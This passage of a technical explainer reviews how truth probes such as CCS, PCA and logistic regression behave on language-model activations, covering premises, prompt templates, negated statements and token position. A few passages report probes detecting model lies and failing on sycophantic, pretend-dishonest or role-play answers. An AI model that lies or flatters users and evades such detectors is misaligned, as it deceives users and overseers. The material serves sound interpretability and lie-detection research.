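A probe should not always ignore the text before a question, because that text can determine whether a statement is true. For example, "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until the context specifies which children. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used sentences like this to measure separately how probes respond to relevant and irrelevant context. One dataset contained statements about a picture the model could not see, such as a statement that four children are playing in water. The other contained school science questions with supporting facts. The label words were "correct" and "incorrect".

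The team trained supervised and unsupervised probes and compared the probability each gave to a statement with and without a premise before it. With Llama-2-7b on the science questions, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave statements an average probability of 0.50 when they had no premise. The average rose to 0.78 after a premise that supported the statement and fell to 0.24 after one that contradicted it, as one would want from a probe for truth.

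They then replaced each premise with random characters or with an unrelated sentence, neither of which should affect the answer. The table gives the size of the resulting change divided by the size of the change the real premise caused, so the ideal value is 0. CCR is a variant of CCS that the team devised for more stable training. It looks for a direction along which x+ and x- are mirror images.

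| Probe | Training texts | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCR (unsupervised) | without premises | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| CCR (unsupervised) | with premises | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |

When probes were trained without premises, meaningless text moved their output about as much as real evidence did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of meaningless text. Supervised probes also responded to it, so labels alone do not make a probe ignore irrelevant text. This gives some support to Farquhar and colleagues, since a gain from an instruction may have nothing to do with what the instruction means.

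The direction these probes find nevertheless reflects more than wording, because Llama-2-13b appears to use it when combining a statement with earlier text. Schouten and colleagues shifted the model's activations for the premises along this direction, away from "true". The probability of statements that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of statements that contradicted them rose.

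They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. In its later layers, the tuned version depended more on whether the text labeled a premise correct or incorrect, and less on whether the model rated the premise as true. If this holds for other models, the wording before a question may matter more for probes on chat models than on base models.

### Five templates and labelled probes

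Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, supply the missing control. All their probes are supervised, so the results concern where truth is readable, not whether an unsupervised method would find it. They used nine sets of statements. Six were about the locations of cities, ranging from single facts to counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, and three were about arithmetic. They presented the statements to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, in five ways:

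- the bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
- the question "Is the following correct?", then the statement and "Answer:"
- a question asking whether the statement is true or false, with the same ending
- a question asking whether the model is able to evaluate the statement's truthfulness, with the same ending
- a version of that last question for arithmetic expressions, with the same ending.

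Probes trained on the four instructed templates pointed in very similar directions, despite the different wording. Their cosine similarity with probes trained on bare statements was mostly low. For the simplest facts about cities, the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular, although both classified those facts almost perfectly from the middle layers on. Truth may therefore lie along different directions under different templates even when the ceiling is constant, as it is on CommonClaim.

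Perpendicular probes can still detect the same property, however. If truth adds ±2 along each of two axes under both templates, one probe can use the first axis and another the second. Their cosine similarity is 0, yet each works on both templates. A more important test is whether a probe trained on bare statements still works on instructed ones. Poulis and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at certain layers for simple facts and their negations, dropped a lot throughout for the counting tasks, and dropped less for arithmetic.

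The instruction also changed how well a probe trained on one subject worked on another. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest sets of city statements without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. But asking whether a statement was correct lowered accuracy on the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, the instruction improved transfer to simple facts for probes trained on counting, but not for those trained on arithmetic.

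One control template replaced the question with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright." and another replaced it with "Read the following sentence." Both still ended in "Answer:". The directions again differed from those for bare statements, though less than with a real instruction. Transfer between subjects did not improve. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. So "Answer:" accounts for much of the change in direction, but the better transfer seems to require a request to judge the statement.

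For supervised probes, the meaning of an instruction matters, in addition to the effect of having more text. No one has tested whether meaning also explains the gain in salience on CommonClaim. All three templates there, including the plain one, asked whether the answer was true or false, so the gain must have come from something beyond that request.

The change in direction also makes pooling templates less effective. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset use bare statements and half use an instruction, and each template represents truth only along its own direction, perpendicular to the other's. Along either direction, the variance due to truth falls from 4, its value if every pair used the matching template, to 2, while a distracting feature that both templates share keeps all of its variance. Pooling several wordings of the same instruction avoids most of this loss because the directions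 for instructed templates are closely aligned.

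## Using negated sentences instead of "Yes" and "No"

Most of the contrast pairs so far combine a question with each of two possible answers. An experimenter can instead pair a statement with its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". These pairs need no label words, and they fit the idea behind CCS well because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Yet probes trained on such pairs have scored anywhere from chance to above 95 percent. This variation seems to arise partly because models represent the truth of affirmative and negated sentences along different directions.

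### What normalization removes from each kind of pair

The texts in a question pair differ in the label word, which is usually at or next to the token whose activations the experimenter reads. In a negation pair, one sentence has "not" in the middle and both end in the same word, so their final activations differ only because the model has carried information forward from "not".

Mean normalization removes the average effect of "Yes" and "No" from question pairs, and the average effect of polarity (whether a sentence is negated) from negation pairs. For negation pairs, answer balance is the share of unnegated statements that are true. An imbalance weakens the truth signal, just as it does in question pairs.

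Negation pairs help separate truth from plausibility. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for their negated versions, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Both sentences in a negation pair have the same likely ending, so this kind of plausibility largely cancels. It does not cancel in a question pair, where "Is Paris in France? Yes" is both true and more plausible than the same question answered "No".

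### Low loss and chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on pairs of short sentences. They took two existing sets of true and false statements, one about science and one about companies, and wrote negations for some of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" for "The earth orbits the sun". They used LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and read the activations at the token before the final full stop.

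They normalized each group by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, not linear probes.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
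| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses were close to zero, but accuracy was close to 50 percent, the lowest possible score when the better of the two labellings is counted. At layers 60 and 56, the probes detected negation instead of truth. They output nearly 1 for affirmative sentences and nearly 0 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. At layer 52, the probe detected another feature unrelated to truth.

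A linear probe is very unlikely to have produced the outputs at layers 60 and 56. After mean normalization, its scores average zero across the affirmative sentences and also across the negated ones, so it can score nearly all affirmative sentences high and nearly all negated ones low only if a few extreme values balance the rest.

Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes also had trouble with negation. Probes trained on affirmative statements about other subjects classified 81 to 83 percent of the science statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 percent of the negated ones. Scores that far below 50 percent mean the probes tended to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

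Adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little. Accuracy on negated science statements was still 53 to 60 percent when the training set included the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies. The training set also contained about 16,000 affirmative statements, so only about 3 percent of it was negated. A probe could therefore fit the data well overall even if it fit the negated statements poorly.

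### Two directions for truth

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. The paper found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. One direction, G, separates true statements from false ones whether they are affirmative or negated. The other, P, also separates them, but its sign flips when the statements are negated. The same structure appeared in LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B.

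Let s be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out the subject matter, the activation is

r = s·G + s·p·P + p·N

where N is the average effect of polarity. Mean normalization removes N if the answers are balanced. The product s·p is +1 whenever the claim without its "not" is true, so P encodes the truth of the unnegated claim.

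| Sentence | s | p | s·p | Activation after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | G + P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −G − P |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | G − P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | −G + P |

Negating a sentence flips both s and p, which leaves their product unchanged. The difference between a sentence and its negation is therefore

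(s·G + s·p·P) − (−s·G + s·p·P) = 2s·G

and P cancels. Other ways of pairing the same four sentences give different results:

| Pair | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its negation | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is not in France" | 2s·G |
| True and false, both affirmative | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Japan" | 2(G + P) |
| True and false, both negated | "Paris is not in Japan" / "Paris is not in France" | 2(G − P) |
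| Equally true, opposite polarity | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is not in Japan" | 2s·P |

The last kind of pair is easy to create by mistake. Someone with two candidate countries for each city might write an affirmative sentence about one and a negated sentence about the other. The two sentences would then be either both true or both false, so they would not differ in truth value. PCA on differences would return P. The resulting probe would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly, so a test on affirmative statements alone would not reveal the problem.

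### Why probes get negated statements backwards

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction G + P. If G and P are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is

(G + P) · (s·G − s·P) = s(|G|² − |P|²)

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two vectors. The probe gets negated statements right if G is longer and wrong if P is longer. The cosine similarity between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, G + P and G − P, depends on the same lengths:

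| Length of G | Length of P | Cosine similarity | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | chance |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | right |

Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. Affirmative and negated statements about cities separated along opposite directions at layer 6, roughly perpendicular directions by layer 11, and the same direction by layer 15. They suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature behaves like P. In later layers, a more abstract feature, closer to truth, becomes more prominent.

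The 37 to 41 percent accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann measured would correspond to a P slightly longer than G. The formula is only a rough guide here because their probes were not linear, but it explains how a probe can do worse than chance without any flaw in its training.

With labels, the remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. P then predicts truth correctly on one half of the data and incorrectly on the other, so only G works on all of it. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, probes generalized better, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the two directions explicitly. It takes the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, which is 2(G + P) here, and the same difference for negated statements,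 which is 2(G − P). The sum of these two differences points along G, and subtracting the second from the first gives a vector along P.

Without labels, mixing affirmative and negated sentences does not guarantee that PCA finds G. If half the pairs contrast a true and a false affirmative sentence and the other half contrast a true and a false negated one, the differences have a variance of 4|G|² along G and 4|P|² along P, so PCA returns the longer of the two. Pairing each sentence with its own negation avoids this because P cancels within every pair.

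### How a hidden layer can recover the negation

If the formula is right, negation pairs should be close to ideal for a linear probe. This makes it harder to explain why Levinstein and Herrmann got near-chance results. One possible reason is that their probes had a hidden layer.

Let G and P be two axes of equal length. After normalization, affirmative sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negated ones lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In both groups, each coordinate has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting means and dividing by standard deviations has done all it can, and no linear probe can tell the groups apart. But affirmative sentences lie on one diagonal and negated sentences on the other. For coordinates a and b, the quantity

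|a + b| − |a − b|

is 2 for every affirmative sentence and −2 for every negated one. A network with a few hidden neurons can compute this, and scaling up the result brings the CCS loss as close to zero as one likes. A probe that follows truth can reach the same loss, so nothing in the loss favours truth over polarity.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and settings, and accuracy never rose above 57 percent. They accept that a more sophisticated normalization would probably hide the grammar better.

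The layers they read may also have been a poor choice. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models favored the correct word in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the affirmative ones. But adding the negation shifted their output in the right direction at least 95 percent of the time. The models had processed the negation, but attention in the later layers still promoted the associated word. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 percent.

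A strong association signal in the late layers would make P longer relative to G, and Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last nine layers. This connection is speculative because Zhou and colleagues studied which word comes next rather than whether a complete sentence is true.

### CCS on cities and numbers

Marks and Tegmark had much more success with CCS. They paired each statement about a city with its negation, and separately paired statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with the same statement using "smaller". The numbers in a statement are never equal, so swapping the word always reverses its truth without adding "not". They applied linear probes to the activations at the full stop ending each statement, using a middle layer for LLaMA-2-13B.

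In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on the number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. This held for CCS and for both supervised methods, logistic regression and a mean-difference probe. The mean-difference probe uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They shifted the activations of vocabulary statements along each probe's direction and measured how much this changed the model's true-or-false judgments. A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse.

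| Training pairs | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
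| Larger and smaller | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

CCS does about as well as logistic regression here, even though it uses no labels. But accuracy alone is not enough to judge a probe. In the 13B model, a CCS probe trained on number comparisons classified vocabulary statements almost perfectly, yet shifting activations along its direction barely changed the model's verdicts.

Marks and Tegmark's experiment differs from Levinstein and Herrmann's in the type of probe, the layer, the model and the statements. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, unambiguous statements in fixed templates, which also makes the effect of "not" more uniform and so easier to subtract. No one has changed these factors one at a time, so the disagreement is still only partly explained.

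### All six pairs at once

The formula predicts separate features for truth (G), the truth of the unnegated claim (P) and polarity (N). Schouten and Bloem found all three in Llama-2-7b. For each city, they wrote four sentences, affirming and denying that it is in the correct country and that it is in an incorrect one. They combined all six possible pairs of these sentences and used their eigenvalue method to rank the directions that flip within pairs.

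According to the formula, the raw differences are:

| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| Affirm correct − deny correct | 2N + 2G |
| Affirm incorrect − deny incorrect | 2N − 2G |
| Affirm correct − affirm incorrect | 2P + 2G |
| Deny correct − deny incorrect | 2P − 2G |
| Affirm correct − deny incorrect | 2N + 2P |
| Affirm incorrect − deny correct | 2N − 2P |

Every pair mixes two features, so no single row separates them. But each mixture appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the features are uncorrelated across all six rows. If G, P and N are perpendicular, analyzing the pooled differences returns each one separately, with the longest first.

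Schouten and Bloem's strongest direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. This matches the prediction well, and the ranking implies that G was longer than P at the layer they used, as it was in the later layers Marks and Tegmark examined.

Schouten and Bloem's method always returns perpendicular directions, so their description of the three directions as orthogonal is not in itself a finding. The evidence for orthogonality is that each direction separated the sentences by one recognizable feature. If G and P had been far from perpendicular, the method would have returned mixtures of them.

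Truth, polarity, and their interaction are constant within each of the four kinds of sentence, so normalizing each kind by subtracting its own average would erase all three features. Subtracting one overall average from all the sentences preserves them.

### Features that stay constant within the pairs

Negation pairs cancel P because polarity changes within each pair, but they cannot separate truth from a feature that affects how truth is represented and never varies in the dataset. A commenter on *Truth is Universal* asked whether G might itself be a mixture that depends on something like the language of the text. Suppose f is +1 for English and −1 for French, and truth contributes s·G + s·f·F. A dataset of English negation pairs gives the difference 2s(G + F). The probe would work on English but might fail on French, where truth lies along G − F.

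Bürger replied that this is possible, but that G had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation. G also worked on 52 scenarios in which a model lies after reading some context. In the July 2024 summary of *Truth is Universal*, a supervised method that estimates G and P separately detected these lies with 95 percent accuracy. Logistic regression reached 79 percent and CCS 73 percent, with an uncertainty of 12 points for CCS. Logistic regression also uses labels, so labels alone do not explain the first method's advantage. In later conference slides, Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8 percent for a linear classifier on the same scenarios.

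Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could estimate the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and assign its negation the probability that the statement is either false or not commonly believed. The two probabilities would always sum to one. For a true but obscure statement, the probe would confidently rate the statement false and its negation true, with no CCS loss. Checking more complicated logical relations would rule out some such features but would not single out truth.

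In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how much truth directions depend on the kind of truth involved. Their statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. For all except ethics, they asked Gemini-3-Pro to write paired true and false statements with varied, plausible-sounding negations, then removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand.

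Varied wording matters most when the negated version is always the false one. Then s and p are equal, so the difference within a pair is 2(G + N), and even a probe trained with labels can succeed by detecting "not". If the false versions use many wordings, no single N appears in all of them, and detecting any one wording helps with only a few pairs. The drawback for an unsupervised probe is that mean normalization subtracts only the average effect of negation, so more of that effect remains when the wording varies, and a few common wordings could act like "Banana" and "Shed".

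Ying and colleagues trained only supervised probes. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, logistic regression probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. They failed on answers the model had changed to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They also failed when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, a setting in which true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

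Ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained only 56 percent of the variation in transfer. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary explained 98 percent. The angle between two directions can be misleading on its own, as it was for the perpendicular but equally accurate probes in the previous section.

Ying and colleagues also found directions specific to one kind of truth. After they removed four general directions from the activations, probes could still classify statements within a single domain but did little better than chance on other domains. We would expect this if truth contributes s(G + D), where D differs between domains. Negation pairs from a single domain always recover G and D together. The study shows that such mixtures exist, but not how CCS would handle them, because it did not train any unsupervised probes or compare varied negations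 with a plain "not".

Choosing whichever labelling scores higher can hide a problem. A probe trained on statements from the pretend-dishonest prompt had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, because it had learned to classify true statements as lies. With the labels swapped, the AUROC would be 0.72, and the same direction would look moderately successful.

Probes show a similar weakness on role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Recognizing the character cannot help a probe there, because both answers have the same prompt. The team, which includes Bürger,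 recommends training data in which truth varies independently of features such as the character. Negation pairs make truth independent of polarity, but the experimenter still has to vary the speaker, the subject and the context.

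## Answer options and the token that is read: nine datasets in Llama-2

Reading activations at the full stop after the label word, instead of at the label word, can lower a probe's accuracy from nearly perfect to about chance. Schouten and Bloem compared the two positions in 2025 on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On statements about the locations of cities, PCA on differences was 99 percent accurate at the answer token, which holds the label word, and 51 percent accurate at the full stop. CCS was at least 98 percent accurate at both.

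### Two neighbouring tokens

In a left-to-right model, a template that ends with the label word and a full stop leaves few tokens where the activations of a pair can differ. The two texts are identical before the label word, so their activations there are too, and subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero.

The next table gives accuracies in percent. The CCS figures are medians over 30 random starts, with the lowest and highest results in brackets where they differ. SNLI contains the picture statements and EntailmentBank the science questions from the earlier experiments with premises. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event.

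| Dataset | PCA, answer token | PCA, full stop | CCS, answer token | CCS, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 56 | 100 | 92 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 51 | 99 | 98 (98–99) |
| Amazon | 94 | 53 | 94 | 93 (92–93) |
| IMDb | 87 | 87 | 87 (86–88) | 88 (87–89) |
| EntailmentBank | 82 | 86 | 86 (84–87) | 93 (48–94) |
| SNLI | 77 | 81 | 86 (49–90) | 85 (81–93) |
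| COPA | 54 | 49 | 55 (51–68) | 47 (47–52) |
| RTE | 49 | 58 | 50 (46–61) | 57 (45–68) |

Some figures are below 50, so Schouten and Bloem cannot have picked the better labelling on the test questions, as many other researchers do.

The accuracy of PCA on differences collapsed at the full stop on three datasets because the method uses only the direction of greatest variance, and the truth signal was in a later direction. The direction of second-greatest variance reached 97 percent accuracy on cities and 92 percent on Amazon, and the fourth direction reached 94 percent on number comparisons.

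The full stop was not always worse. PCA gained four points there on both SNLI and EntailmentBank, and the CCS median on EntailmentBank rose by seven. The kind of task does not explain the pattern either, since Amazon and IMDb both involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, yet accuracy collapsed only on Amazon. The templates may be the reason, because Amazon's has both label words just before the answer and IMDb's puts the question before the review, but the reviews also differ.

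Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, preferred to read the full stop, because PCA on single statements at the final word sometimes grouped statements that ended in the same word, such as "China", whether they were true or false. Contrast pairs whose two texts share the final word largely avoid this problem, because subtraction cancels that word's contribution.

### Why a full stop carries truth at all

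Models seem to store information about a sentence at its closing full stop, even though a full stop has little meaning of its own. Marks and Tegmark tested this by giving LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on the claim that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt that was identical except that it named Toronto, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "TRUE". The influential activations were at the city's name, the end of the prompt, and the claim's final word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this last group as representing whether the claim is true.

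*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Swapping the activations of a whole first sentence strongly affected the output in the earliest layers and much less in later ones. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the influence of the sentence's full stop peaked at about the layer where the sentence's own influence dropped. This suggests that these models copy information from the sentence to the full stop, although the timing alone does not prove it.

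This copying may lose information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize reading only the last token, because a truth signal from earlier in the sentence may not persist to that point. Their method scores every token and uses labels to learn which ones carry the signal.

The comparison covers one layer, halfway through Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. The better of the two token positions could differ at other layers if information moves between tokens from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a single layer for much the same reason.

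### How PCA can miss a truth direction that CCS finds

Schouten and Bloem think PCA fails at the full stop token because it picks a direction with high overall variance. A strong feature that both texts share can leave a large remainder after subtraction, as with "Banana" and "Shed".

Let X and Y again be the scores of x+ and x- along a direction. Suppose a shared feature adds 3 to both scores in half the pairs and subtracts 3 from both in the rest, and a remainder unrelated to truth raises one score and lowers the other by 1.5. The possible scores (X, Y) are then (4.5, 1.5), (1.5, 4.5), (−1.5, −4.5) and (−4.5, −1.5). Along the truth direction, the scores are (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

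| Direction | Ordinary variance, E[X²] + E[Y²] | Variance of the difference | Change | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 4 | +2 | 0.07 |
| Shared feature with a remainder | 22.5 | 9 | −13.5 | 0.98 |

PCA on differences uses only the third column, so it selects the shared feature. CCS rejects that feature because the two texts of a pair usually both get high probabilities or both get low ones. The fourth column would also have led to the right choice, since subtracting the two scores increases the variance along the truth direction and reduces it along the other.

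This example would produce the pattern at the full stop, but nobody has identified the feature that actually came first on cities, Amazon or number comparisons.

PCA does not always lose to CCS. In the 2023 tests by Fry and colleagues, PCA on differences averaged 73 percent and CCS 71.

### What the confidence term does to CCS

In Schouten and Bloem's ablation of the CCS loss, the confidence term alone did about as well as the full loss. The consistency term alone did much worse, even though consistency is supposed to distinguish truth.

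The consistency term measures errors in absolute size, so it can favor a direction along which the activations hardly vary over one that tracks truth. A typical pair might have scores of 0.02 and 0.01 along such a low-variance direction. The probabilities are then 0.505 and 0.502, which sum to nearly one, and the consistency term is about 0.00006. Along a realistic truth direction, the scores might be 1.2 and −0.8. The probabilities then sum to 1.08, and the consistency term is 0.006, about a hundred times higher.

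The confidence term corrects this by rewarding large scores, but it also pulls CCS towards directions of high variance. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should instead require the sum of the two scores to be small relative to the scores themselves. In the nearly empty direction, the sum is 0.03, which is larger than either score. In the truth direction, the sum is 0.4, which is small compared with the scores' magnitudes of 1.2 and 0.8.

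### Contrastive eigenproblems

Their replacement for CCS looks for the directions in which subtracting the members of a pair increases the variance most, compared with the ordinary variance of the activations:

change = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = −2E[XY]

This is the consistency part of the formula that EleutherAI derived for PCA on differences, without the part that rewards high variance. Adding the pair members instead of subtracting them gives +2E[XY], which ranks the same directions in reverse order.

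Finding the directions means solving an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns perpendicular directions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is the change in variance along that direction. The calculation has no random start, so it gives the same answer every time.

Two earlier methods use nearly the same formula. Fry and colleagues' loss weighs the variance of the differences against the variance of the sums. If each variance has a weight of one half, the loss equals 2E[XY], and minimizing it gives the same direction. CCR, the mirror-image method of Schouten and colleagues, also gives this direction if it uses squared distances.

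At the full stop, the new method scored 99 percent on cities and 93 percent on both Amazon and number comparisons, so it avoided all three of PCA's failures. It is still sensitive to scale, because a feature that flips within pairs exactly as truth does, but with twice the amplitude, has four times the eigenvalue.

Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by the ordinary variance instead of subtracting it. Along any direction, the result is 2 if the two texts' scores are exact mirror images, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are equal, whatever their scale. However, an activation in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 coordinates, and with fewer training pairs than that, some directions produce exact mirror images by chance. An experimenter has to exclude these, for example by first discarding directions along which the data barely vary. The two versions performed similarly on most datasets. The largest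 gap was on SNLI at the answer token, where the ratio scored 73 percent and the difference scored 82 percent.

### When random starts disagree

CCS was stable on the five simplest datasets, where the best and worst of the 30 starts differed by at most two points at either token. On SNLI, the starts ranged from 49 to 90 percent at the answer token. On EntailmentBank, the median was higher at the full stop than at the answer token, but the range was 46 points rather than three, so relying on a single run was riskier at the full stop.

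The new method removes this risk but does not match the best CCS runs. It scored 89 percent on EntailmentBank at the full stop and 82 percent on SNLI at the answer token, each four points below the CCS median.

Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss, and they also used the loss to choose which part of UnifiedQA to read. The model has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output, and they read the encoder because its loss was generally lower. Fry and colleagues' results cast doubt on that choice. In their tests, CCS averaged 69 percent accuracy on the encoder and 83 percent on the decoder. On BoolQ, the encoder probe's predictions were much more confident than the decoder probe's, but only 52 percent of them were correct, compared with 98 percent for the decoder.

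### What the eigenvalues reveal about the pairs

On Amazon, Schouten and Bloem found one eigenvalue clearly above the rest, as one would expect if the pairs differ in only one feature. Two stood out on COPA, and the eigenvalues on SNLI were more even. CCS results varied most between starting points on the datasets with more even eigenvalues. This makes sense because several directions then satisfy the loss about equally well, and the starting point determines which one CCS finds.

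The individual PCA directions on SNLI support this reading. At the answer token, the first and third directions each classified 77 percent of the pairs correctly, so the information about truth was split between them. If their errors were independent, adding the two scores would give an accuracy of about 85 percent, close to the CCS median of 86.

The wording of SNLI statements could also create an additional feature. The statements are supposed to follow from or contradict a description of a picture, but their wording alone often reveals the answer. Schouten and colleagues found that an unsupervised probe trained without the descriptions scored 63 percent and hardly responded to them. One direction might therefore track how a statement relates to the description, and another how the statement sounds by itself. No one has checked whether the two directions differ in this way.

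### COPA and the unpleasant option

Schouten and Bloem examined what the directions encode on COPA. A typical prompt gives the event "The bar closed", offers "It was crowded" as choice 1 and "It was 3 AM" as choice 2, and asks which is the more likely cause. The two texts in the pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

The top direction predicted the right answer only 53 percent of the time. To find out what it tracked, they read the questions with the most extreme scores:

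| Event | Higher-scoring option | Score | Lower-scoring option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.23 | His guests were gracious. | −2.25 |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.06 | I lit a candle. | −2.18 |
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. | 3.91 | She validated her theory. | −2.94 |

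The top direction evidently tracked sentiment. The more unpleasant option got the higher score, whether or not it was the sensible answer. When neither option was notably pleasant or unpleasant, as with a car that either accelerates or has a door open, both scores were close to zero.

The second direction predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time. The best of the 30 CCS starts reached 68 percent, but finding that start requires labels. The two-point difference means little by itself, because Burns and colleagues had only 200 COPA questions for testing, and a score of 70 percent on that many questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The more useful result is that the truth direction came second, as it did in PCA on differences, where it scored 71 percent. With activations read at the full stop, none of PCA's first four directions scored above 53 percent, and the fifth scored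 65 percent.

Suppose a text scores 2 for sentiment if its chosen option is unpleasant and −2 if it is pleasant, while truth again scores 1 or −1. If the two options always differ in sentiment, the change in variance is 8 for sentiment and 2 for truth. When both options have the same sentiment, X and Y are equal and the pair counts against the sentiment direction. Sentiment therefore beats truth only if the options differ in sentiment in more than 62.5 percent of the questions. For PCA on differences, the threshold is only 25 percent, because pairs with equal scores add nothing to the variance of the differences but don't count against the direction.

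Mean normalization does not help, since the unpleasant option is sometimes choice 1 and sometimes choice 2.

### A single large eigenvalue is not proof of truth

The problem was visible in the eigenvalues on COPA because sentiment and the right answer were nearly unrelated. It is harder to see in a dataset where the two are correlated. The next table continues the example. In it, the options always differ in sentiment, and the directions for sentiment and truth are perpendicular.

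| Questions where the unpleasant option is right | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the pairs appear to isolate one feature perfectly. The top direction would also classify every question correctly, although sentiment contributes four times as much to its scores as truth does. The direction would fail on a dataset where the pleasant options are right.

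### Numbered options and meaningful label words

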